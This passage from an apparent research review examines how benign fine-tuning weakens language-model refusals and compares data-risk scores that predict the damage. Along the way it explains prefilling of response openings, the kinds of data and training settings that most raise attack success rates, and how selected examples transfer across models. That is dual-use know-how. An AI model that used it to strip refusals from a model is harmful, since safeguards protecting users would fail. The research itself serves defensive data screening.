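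One high-risk example asks for views on parenting and gets a long personal reflection. One low-risk example asks whether cats have wings, and another gives a paragraph about a biologist and asks what his main research interest was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that open-ended examples increase a model's compliance more. Brainstorming answers are often lists, so this partly agrees with the 2024 findings. Dolly has no category for math, so these results don't cover arithmetic.

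The finding about length is harder to reconcile with other work. Guan et al. and Bach et al. identified damaging examples by gradient size, and these mostly had short answers. SafeTulu's removed examples also tended to be short.

Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Bach and colleagues used Dolly and two of the same models as Zhang and colleagues. The scoring methods are a more likely cause. Gradient size favors answers the model finds hard to predict, whereas DataShield measures how much a response resembles compliance.

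These findings may be compatible because some short answers are more surprising than others. If the prompt contains a passage with the answer, the model can predict a short reply easily and learns little from it. "Moon River", which Guan and colleagues' score selected, came with no passage, so the model had to produce an unexpected phrase. DataShield's safest examples may be mostly predictable answers, while gradient size picks out those that are hard to predict. Testing this would require comparing answers of equal length that differ in how well the model predicts them.

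The data for SafeTulu was also different, since Tulu 3 is a much larger and more varied mixture than Dolly. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 without refusal anchors.

### Refusal may depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues give the most detailed explanation for why lists and short answers weaken refusals. They argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no refusal training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 5.4% when the researchers made its responses begin with "I cannot fulfill".

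They also compared the probabilities that the aligned and base models gave to each token of a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so refusal training does little to stop a response once it has started as an answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

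An example may weaken refusals just by teaching the model to begin its responses differently. He et al. proposed this as a reason why training on lists weakens refusals, since it may shift the opening from an apology to "1." A one-word answer could have a similar effect.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea by restricting how much fine-tuning could change the opening tokens. Their loss function multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position $t$ by the weight

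$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is the probability under the original aligned model, $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was originally. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how fast the weight shrinks, and Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token 7.4 times as likely, the weight is about 0.04 at the third position and 0.90 at the tenth. The model can therefore keep learning the later tokens but not the early ones.

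The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 1.5% before fine-tuning. Task scores measure overlap with the reference text for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for math.

| Training data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, restricted | Task score, ordinary | Task score, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
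| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Protecting five tokens prevented most of the damage and only slightly reduced performance on the first two tasks, which is strong evidence that response openings matter for this model. The same experiment with Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT is uninformative because ordinary fine-tuning never raised the model's ASR above 2.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Fine-tuning on DataShield's high-risk examples changed the models' token probabilities on harmful requests most at the start of the response, while low-risk examples changed them little at any position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the refusal training of current models as shallow, though it cites the 2024 work for this.

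Other results suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to continue a refusal as well as its tendency to start one. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and then made its responses begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The phrase lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version trained on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version trained on 256. The second version therefore still answered about a third of the requests after starting to refuse. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers only 14.4% of the time after "I apologize", although the models and judges differ.

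### Or fine-tuning may make the model more compliant

The other explanation, which Zhang and colleagues drew from their activation measurements, is that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant but leaves its recognition of harm intact. The compliance and harm directions they measured were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so activations can shift along one with little shift along the other. This explanation also fits Dolly's open-ended questions, whose long answers don't share a distinctive opening.

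Guo and colleagues report compatible results. They decoded the hidden state at each layer as if it were the final one, to see whether it favored words that begin a refusal or an answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0% after damage from 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after damage from 5,000. A model that had forgotten what counts as harmful would probably need more safety examples.

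Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's hidden state from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. They take this as proof that the final layer's computation is the main cause, but copying that state would probably restore the preference whatever the cause, because it almost completely determines the next token. The effect also increases from layer to layer, which is more informative because it suggests that changes in the later layers contribute to the damage.

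These measurements support the claim that recognition of harm survives, but they don't rule out the first-token explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured at the last token of the prompt, and Guo and colleagues measured at the first position of the response. At both points, the model is computing how to begin its response, so a shift toward compliance there could be a change in its general tendency to comply or just a change in its likely opening words.

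*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more specific version of the compliance explanation, in which the important factor is the change in behavior that an example requires. If the aligned model would have refused a harmless request, training it to answer teaches the same change from refusing to complying that openly harmful data does. In the paper's experiments, this change spread to harmful requests only if it was large and the model couldn't fit the training data through a narrow shortcut, such as ignoring a superficial feature of the prompts. When initial refusal rates were about the same, the presence or absence of a shortcut changed the ASR by more than a factor of ten, though each condition was run only once.

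This account explains why some harmless data is as damaging as harmful data, but it can't fully explain the results for lists. Rewriting an answer as a list doesn't change the question, so the model is no more likely to refuse it. The aligned model was probably already willing to answer nearly all of those questions, yet the attack success rate still rose more than fourfold.

### How to tell the explanations apart

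The two explanations overlap, since a more compliant model will also begin its responses differently. But they differ on which part of a training example causes the damage. Researchers could test this by repeating the list experiment with an ordinary sentence before each list. Most of the damage should disappear if the openings cause it, but the ASR should stay high if the list format itself makes the model more compliant.

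Another test would be to train on DataShield's high-risk examples while limiting how much the model's predictions for the first five response tokens can change, as Qi and colleagues did. They tested this on whole datasets with a 2023 model, so it isn't clear whether it would also protect newer models from long, open-ended answers. If the ASR still rose sharply, something later in the response must be weakening refusals, and a score based on only the first ten tokens would miss it.

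## How well the scores forecast safety loss

Most of the original tests compared a model trained on a score's riskiest examples with one trained on its safest examples or on random ones. These tests showed that several scores can find small sets of very damaging data, but they gave little evidence about the rest of the ranking, and most used a single set of training settings. Later experiments tested whole rankings, varied the settings and compared entire datasets, with mixed results.

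### Why tests at the two ends are not enough

He and colleagues trained on the 100 highest-scored and the 100 lowest-scored of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. These 200 examples are 0.4% of the dataset, and the results provide no evidence about the rest. A filter that drops the highest-scored fifth has its cutoff near the 10,400th example, well inside the untested range.

Examples in the middle are also harder to rank because their scores usually lie much closer together than those at the very top. A small error can move one of them past thousands of others, but it rarely moves a top example far.

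Testing only the data ranked riskiest and safest can also miss errors in the middle of the ranking. Suppose that training on each fifth of a dataset, from the one ranked riskiest to the one ranked safest, gave ASRs of 30%, 5%, 40%, 45% and 10%. A developer who dropped the fifth ranked riskiest would keep the two most damaging ones. A test of only the first and last fifths would miss this, because the first has three times the ASR of the last, so the score would look useful.

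### Quintile tests on three models

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* has the fullest comparison of whole rankings. For each of three models, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with six methods. They then trained a separate model on 1,000 examples from each fifth of each ranking and measured its ASR on CategoricalHarmfulQA, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

One of the six methods is an existing reward model trained to rate how unsafe a response is. It uses only the text of the example, not the model being fine-tuned. SQSD compares the effect of one training step with directions from earlier harmful and safety training. The table gives the ASR on Dolly in percent. The SQSD rows use the danger direction from BeaverTails.

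| Model | Method | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Bidirectional anchoring (gradients) | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | LARF | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bidirectional anchoring (gradients) | 56.6 | 50.4 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
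| Llama-3.1-8B | LARF | 61.3 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 67.6 | 43.3 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQSD | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Bidirectional anchoring (gradients) | 22.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | LARF | 1.3 | 3.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reward model | 44.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQSD | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

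On Qwen3, the group of examples that bidirectional anchoring ranked as riskiest did the least damage of the five, and the middle group did the most. LARF separated the two ends of the same dataset by 83 points, compared with 69 for SQSD. However, LARF's fourth group did more damage than its third, and its ranking was nearly useless on Llama-2.

The next table summarizes all the settings, each of which pairs one model with one dataset. Each method has six settings except SQSD, which has 12 because Wang and colleagues tested it with two danger directions. The average gap is the ASR for the riskiest group minus the ASR for the safest, in percentage points. Ties count as correctly ordered.

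| Method | All five groups in order | Middle three groups in order | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation matching | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.6 |
| Corrected self-influence | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6.5 |
| Bidirectional anchoring (gradients) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6.7 |
| LARF | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 33.8 |
| Reward model | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 43.8 |
| SQSD | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 49.9 |

A random ordering of three groups is correct one time in six. By that standard, LARF, bidirectional anchoring and self-influence did no better than chance in the middle of the ranking. A random ordering of five groups is correct only one time in 120, so SQSD's ten successes are almost certainly not luck.

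The reward model's average gap was only six points smaller than SQSD's. This is surprising, because safety classifiers had flagged none of the damaging examples that Guan and colleagues selected. SQSD's average gap was 55.3 points with the BeaverTails direction but 44.5 with the Aegis direction, almost the same as the reward model's.

One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues don't describe removing harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly first, as He et al. and Guan et al. did. The reward model may therefore have found a small amount of openly unsafe text. This would fit the results, since the ASR usually fell steeply after the riskiest group and then followed no clear order. On Alpaca, for example, the ASR for Llama-3.1 was 70.2% for the riskiest group, then 7.5%, 34.0%, 15.5% and 15.8% for the next four.

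### How far to trust the comparison

Wang and colleagues designed SQSD and re-implemented the other methods. They sometimes chose SQSD's starting checkpoint after seeing how well the resulting scores predicted damage, an advantage no other method had.

Their versions of the other methods differ from the originals. For bidirectional anchoring, they gave the refusals twice the weight of the harmful answers, and they don't mention the original's limit of ten response tokens. For LARF, they describe comparing hidden states by inner product instead of cosine similarity, which would let the magnitude of a hidden state affect the score. For Llama-2, they used the 11th layer, the earliest that LARF's search covers, so the most sensitive layer may be outside the range it searches. These differences could account for some of the poor results.

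The training was also very different. In the original study, He and colleagues trained all the parameters on 100 examples for 25 steps. Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on 1,000 examples for 1,250 steps, making ten passes in batches of eight. Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't show that the original results were wrong.

Each ASR in the quintile tests appears to come from a single run. If these runs varied as much as those of He and colleagues on random Alpaca examples, the difference between two ASRs would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain a swap between neighboring groups, or the correct order of SQSD's last three groups on Qwen3 (10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%). Runs on 1,000 examples may vary less.

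The order also depends on the test questions. SQSD's groups were in order in nine of 12 settings on each of AdvBench and HEx-PHI. (The paper reports ten on HEx-PHI, but in one of them the ASR rises from 23.1% in the third group to 26.9% in the fourth.) The test sets differed most for Qwen3 trained on SQSD's third group of Alpaca examples. It answered 18.7% of the requests in CategoricalHarmfulQA, 27.6% of those in HEx-PHI and 76.0% of those in AdvBench, where this group was the most damaging of the five. LARF did better on AdvBench, where its groups for Qwen3 were in order on both training datasets.

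### Learning rate, batch size and the amount of data

The training settings can change the amount of damage a great deal. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on all of Alpaca for one pass with different settings. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 0.3% before training and rose to the following levels:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
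| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

All eight runs used the same data and starting model, so a score computed before training would have been the same for each, yet the attack success rate (ASR) varied by a factor of three. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR fell with more passes over the data, from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five.

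*DataRx* (2026), a paper on safer fine-tuning for specific tasks, reports a similar effect of the learning rate. Raising it from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ greatly increased the loss of safety in Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would tend to choose the more damaging setting. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates.

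Changing the training settings seems to affect how much damage the examples do more than which examples do the most. After one pass over 100 examples in batches of 20, He and colleagues got an attack success rate of 48.8% for the examples their gradient score ranked highest and 7.3% for those it ranked lowest. With batches of ten, and so twice as many steps, the rates were 55.8% and 23.5%. The highest-scored examples still did much more damage, but the lowest-scored ones were no longer close to safe. He and colleagues think small batches suit the score because it compares the gradients of single examples, while a large batch averages many gradients.

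Guan and colleagues found that their selected examples did the most damage with batch sizes of 10 to 20, and that the damage rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They suggest that selecting more than about 100 examples did less damage because larger selections include more data that has little to do with harmfulness.

When examples aren't specially selected, training on more of them can do more damage. He et al. measured an attack success rate of 8.2% after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 44.8% after training on the whole dataset, even though the whole-dataset run used only one pass and large batches.

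### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The choice between training all the weights and training only a LoRA can affect safety loss more than the choice of examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. The ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% with full fine-tuning but was 2.4% with a LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the ASR was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with a LoRA.

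In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues trained two small models on several datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the models' responses to AdvBench from 1 to 5. One dataset, "Alpaca top 100", contains examples chosen with a risk score based on gradient matching.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
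|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Alpaca top 100 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Pure-Bad | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

With full fine-tuning, the selected examples did far more damage to the Llama model than random ones (3.70 against 1.76). With LoRA, they did no more damage than random ones (1.18 against 1.31), although LoRA could still weaken refusals, since openly harmful data raised the rating to 4.89. A developer who uses LoRA therefore can't assume that a ranking tested with full fine-tuning still holds.

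### When the safest examples also do damage

Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning to argue that the particular choice of examples is not the main cause of the damage. They used the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the versions with 256 and about 10,000 extra refusal examples. They trained each version on 100 random Alpaca examples, and on the 100 that two gradient scores ranked as safest. The ASR on HEx-PHI, in percent, was:

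| Model version | 100 random | Lowest gradient similarity to harmful data | Lowest score with Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding risky examples reduced the damage in five of the six cases, but the attack success rate stayed above 50% in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict, where training gradients work against safety, affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. They attribute the damage to a few sensitive directions in the model's last layers, which help turn the recognition of harm into a refusal. They found that fine-tuning on 100 examples made the refusal loss 11.2 times as sharply curved in one matrix of the final layer, while the loss on science questions became only 1.2 times as sharply curved.

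The experiment is limited evidence against gradient scores because it didn't test bidirectional anchoring. As Guo and colleagues describe it, their similarity score compares examples only with harmful answers, a method that had already done poorly at ranking Alpaca examples in 2024.

Their training also damaged the model's general knowledge. With full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When almost any data does this much damage, the examples may differ too little for a score to predict much, even if it ranks them correctly under gentler training. The test still shows that low scores don't guarantee safety and that training settings also need attention.

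Guo and colleagues also cite *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper by Minseon Kim and others that attributes much of the safety loss to aggressive training settings. The experiments with learning rates support this view, but settings can't be the whole explanation. In the quintile tests, every group had the same number of examples and the same settings, yet the ASR ranged from 2.6% to 71.3% across groups for one model and dataset.

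### How examples act together

The methods score each example's risk separately, but the quintile tests suggest that an example's contribution depends on the rest of the data. If every example added a fixed amount to the ASR, the average ASR over the five groups would be about the same however a method sorted the data. For Qwen3 on Dolly, the average was 21.8% with bidirectional anchoring, 24.1% with SQSD and 37.6% with LARF. Some of the difference could come from variation between runs, but certain examples may also do more damage when they are in the same training set.

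Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this idea more directly. They used the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, a method that needs no harmful anchors. They then picked a cluster of requests for lists and trained the model on 100 random examples from it. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 Alpaca examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of harmful data. For Dolly, the figures were 68.7% and 52.3%.

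They conclude that a very uniform training set leads the model to fit a narrow pattern, which weakens its refusals. This is plausible, but the Alpaca cluster they chose consisted of lists, and training on lists weakens refusals even when the examples are chosen at random. Training on a uniform cluster of another kind, such as short factual questions, would separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the list format.

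### What the first training step leaves out

Gradient matching estimates the effect of a single step, so it can miss the delayed damage that Springer and colleagues' theory predicts. Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned model's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point, and $H$ the Hessian of the same loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After training for a short time $t$, the parameters have moved by approximately

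$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\, g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g$$

A first-step score depends only on $g$. In the theory, $g$ is almost perpendicular to the few parameter directions on which refusals depend, so the first term barely affects refusals. If $Hg$ points along these directions, the second term moves the model along them by an amount proportional to $t^2$. Near the aligned model, the loss of safety grows with the square of this movement, and so with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the loss of safety by about 16.

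A score based only on the first training step can miss damage that appears later, as a toy example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows. Suppose refusals depend only on $y$, the fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$, and the model starts at $(0, 0)$. The gradient there is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step changes only $x$, and the data would count as harmless under a first-step score. But once $x$ is above zero, the gradient also has a component along $y$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $y$ is 0 after one step, 0.10 after five and 0.47 after ten. If the damage is proportional to $y^2$, it is about 22 times as large after ten steps as after five.

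The theory covers only an early phase of training, and it assumes that the curvature pushes the model toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this push because doing so takes too much computation for large models. They did find that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity, as the theory requires. A first-step score can still be useful, since in their results the examples selected by gradient matching were among the most damaging harmless data with full fine-tuning. In the theory, a first-step score is useful when $g$ already points partly along the sensitive directions.

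The difference in training length may help explain why bidirectional anchoring did well in the 2024 tests and badly in the quintile tests. A gradient computed on the aligned model predicts the effect of 25 training steps much better than the effect of 1,250. SQSD avoids part of this problem by computing some of its gradients at a late checkpoint from a pilot run.

Springer and colleagues also tested a measure for whole datasets, called the overlap score. For a weight change $\Delta W$ it is

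$$\text{OS} = (P\, \Delta W)^\top F\, (P\, \Delta W)$$

Here $P$ is a random projection that reduces the weight change to 4,096 numbers, and $F$ is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe responses are to weight changes in each direction. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice, and low for ordinary data.

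The paper describes the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but the score depends on $\Delta W$, the change fine-tuning has already made. A developer would have to train the model first, and could then test it directly on harmful requests. The score also failed to separate the Alpaca top 100 from ordinary data, the case that matters most for screening. With LoRA, it had no clear relationship with harmfulness. One possible reason given in the paper is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, making measurements on the original model less reliable.

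### Similarity between whole datasets

Hsiung and colleagues also asked whether a fine-tuning dataset does more damage when it resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Developers of aligned models rarely publish that data, so Hsiung's team built its own aligned models from the Llama-2 base models. The team trained each one on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety data made up of 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to them.

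For each later fine-tuning task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar their final-layer hidden states were to those of the task data. They then built three models, using the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 random ones, and three more using sets of 1,000 chosen the same way. They fine-tuned every model on the task. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, as judged by a moderation model, after two harmless tasks, Alpaca and SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations).

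| Model and task | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Models whose safety data was least similar to the task data kept more of their refusals in all four rows. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the larger model on SAMSum. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that similarity between the safety data and the task data makes refusals fragile.

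The effect is smaller than this figure suggests. Averaged over the tasks, the 13B models with the most similar safety data already had an ASR of 16.7% before fine-tuning, against 10.3% for those with the least similar, so much of the gap may not have come from fine-tuning. The pattern also has exceptions. When the 7B model had only 1,000 safety examples, its ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca was highest for the random set (56.3%, against 48.3% for the most similar and 45.3% for the least similar). After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the 7B model had a slightly higher ASR with the 5,000 least similar safety examples than with the 5,000 most similar (69.7% against 67.0%).

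The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 examples instead of 5,000 random ones lowered the ASR by 7 to 23 percentage points. In one test, adding safety examples during fine-tuning had an even larger effect. When they made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the 7B model's ASR fell from 39.0% to 4.3% with the most similar safety data and from 35.7% to 2.0% with the least similar.

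Hsiung and colleagues' conclusion may not contradict bidirectional anchoring, which treats similarity to refusals as a sign that an example is safe. They compare hidden states, while bidirectional anchoring compares gradients, and two examples can have similar hidden states even when training on them pushes the weights in opposite directions.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's dataset with the safety data of several aligned models and choose the model with the lowest similarity. This requires access to the safety data, and their experiments don't test it directly. They varied the safety data for a fixed task instead of ranking many datasets for a fixed model. They also used hidden states from only one layer of one model, and they acknowledge that another layer could give different similarities.

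*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how much safety a model must give up to gain a new skill. The amount depends on several factors, including the similarity between datasets and the shape of the loss around the aligned model, so the theory implies that a measure based on data alone is incomplete.

### Ranking examples is easier than predicting an ASR

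These scores rank data by risk, often only roughly, and none of them predicts the ASR to within a stated margin. SQSD ranked whole datasets better than the other scores did, but with the BeaverTails direction, the ASR for its riskiest group ranged from 30.0% to 79.8% across the six combinations of model and dataset. The ASR for its safest group was more predictable, at 4.7% or less in all six.

A calibrated forecast is difficult partly because the ASR counts answers, while training changes probabilities. Suppose a test has five harmful requests, and a model answers a request when its log odds of answering instead of refusing are above zero. For one aligned model, the log odds are −8, −5, −3, −1.5 and −0.5. For another, they are −9, −8, −7, −6 and −5. Both models refuse every request, so their ASR is 0%. If fine-tuning raises all the log odds by 2, the first model answers two of the five requests,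 and its ASR rises to 40%, while the second model's stays at 0%. To predict the ASR, a developer would have to know how close the model is to answering each request as well as how far the data will move it.

Most of the scores are also sums or differences of similarities, so they have no natural units and no score value corresponds to a particular ASR.

A developer can get a rough forecast by training a separate copy of the model on a small sample from each fifth of the ranking, using the planned settings, and measuring the attack success rate each time. The results would show whether the ranking holds for that model and where the damage becomes unacceptable. They would be only a guide to the final run, because a larger and more varied training set can do a different amount of damage than its parts do separately.

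## Whether scores carry over to other models

In most of the experiments, researchers scored the data with the same model they later fine-tuned. A developer may need to use a different model for scoring, because the target is too large to compute a gradient for every example or because its owner sells access but keeps the weights private. Three claims then need separate evidence: that data selected with one model weakens another's refusals, that a full ranking of the examples carries over, and that a filter built with one model protects another.

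### Damaging examples selected with another model

He and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to select 100 Alpaca examples with each of their scores, then fine-tuned three other aligned models on the same examples. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-3.5, with standard deviations over five runs in parentheses.

| Fine-tuned model | Representation matching | Bidirectional anchoring | 100 random |
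|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (made the selection) | 71.0% (2.0) | 66.5% (5.5) | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.8% (3.6) | 61.8% (4.0) | 28.8% (8.5) |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% (9.5) | 43.3% (11.3) | 25.9% (3.4) |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3% (5.1) | 48.8% (7.5) | 34.2% (8.0) |

The selected examples weakened refusals more than random ones in every model, but the margin was smaller for models less closely related to Llama-2-7B. For representation matching, the margin was 58 points on Llama-2-7B, 43 on the larger Llama-2, 31 on Llama-3 and 15 on Gemma, which Google developed. For the gradient score, it was about 54 points on Llama-2-7B, then 33, 17 and 15 on the other three.

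The margin between selected and random examples shrinks partly because random examples damaged the other three models more than they damaged Llama-2-7B, which left less room for a difference. He et al. also trained Gemma with a lower learning rate ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $5 \times 10^{-5}$). They didn't select examples for Llama-3 or Gemma using that model's own scores, so we can't tell how much of the shrinking margin comes from using another model's scores.

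The transferred data sometimes did more damage to the new model than to the one used to select it. On Dolly, the examples selected with Llama-2-7B by representation matching gave an ASR of 31.8% for that model and 63.1% for Llama-2-13B, where random examples gave 19.7%. The damaging effect of these examples is therefore not specific to the smaller model.

Guan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to select 100 examples by their corrected self-influence score, then fine-tuned six other models on them. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, and trained LoRAs for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. All six became more harmful.

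This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because Guan and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with its original version, not with one fine-tuned on random examples. In the other study, random Alpaca examples alone gave Gemma-7B an ASR of 34.2%. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-3}$, 40 times the rate in the LoRA quintile tests of SQSD. In a separate experiment with Qwen2-7B, the selected examples did far more damage than random ones, but it isn't clear which model was used to select them.

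### Whole rankings

Reusing a ranking would save the most work with SQSD, which requires several training runs before it can score anything. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports five quintile tests in which the scores came from a different model or kind of fine-tuning than the final training used. The table shows the ASR on CategoricalHarmfulQA, in percent, for these tests and, for comparison, three tests that ranked the data by the model's own scores.

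| Scored with | Fine-tuned model | Data | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (same model) | Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
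| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Dolly | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, LoRA (same model) | Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

All five transferred rankings were in the right order, if the tie for Qwen3-14B counts as correct. A random ranking would rarely be in the right order even once, so this is strong evidence that some of the information carries over to other models.

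Llama's scores ranked Alpaca examples by their risk to Qwen almost as well as Qwen's own scores did. Qwen's scores identified the Dolly examples most damaging to Llama but not the safest ones. Llama answered 28.0% of the harmful requests after training on the fifth that Qwen's scores ranked safest, about six times the rate with Llama's own scores. The three lowest-ranked groups differed by less than six percentage points, so the ranking barely distinguished them. Wang and colleagues tested each direction of transfer on a different dataset, so the datasets as well as the models could explain the difference.

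A reward model that rates only the text of an example is a useful baseline for transferred scores, because it produces the same ranking whichever model the developer trains. For Qwen on Alpaca, the gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points with the reward model and 40.9 with Llama's SQSD scores. For Llama on Dolly, it was 47.5 points with the reward model and 51.6 with Qwen's SQSD scores. The transferred scores separated the riskiest and safest groups about as well as the reward model, which uses no information about Llama or Qwen. They did better in the middle of the ranking, where the reward model's groups were out of order in both cases.

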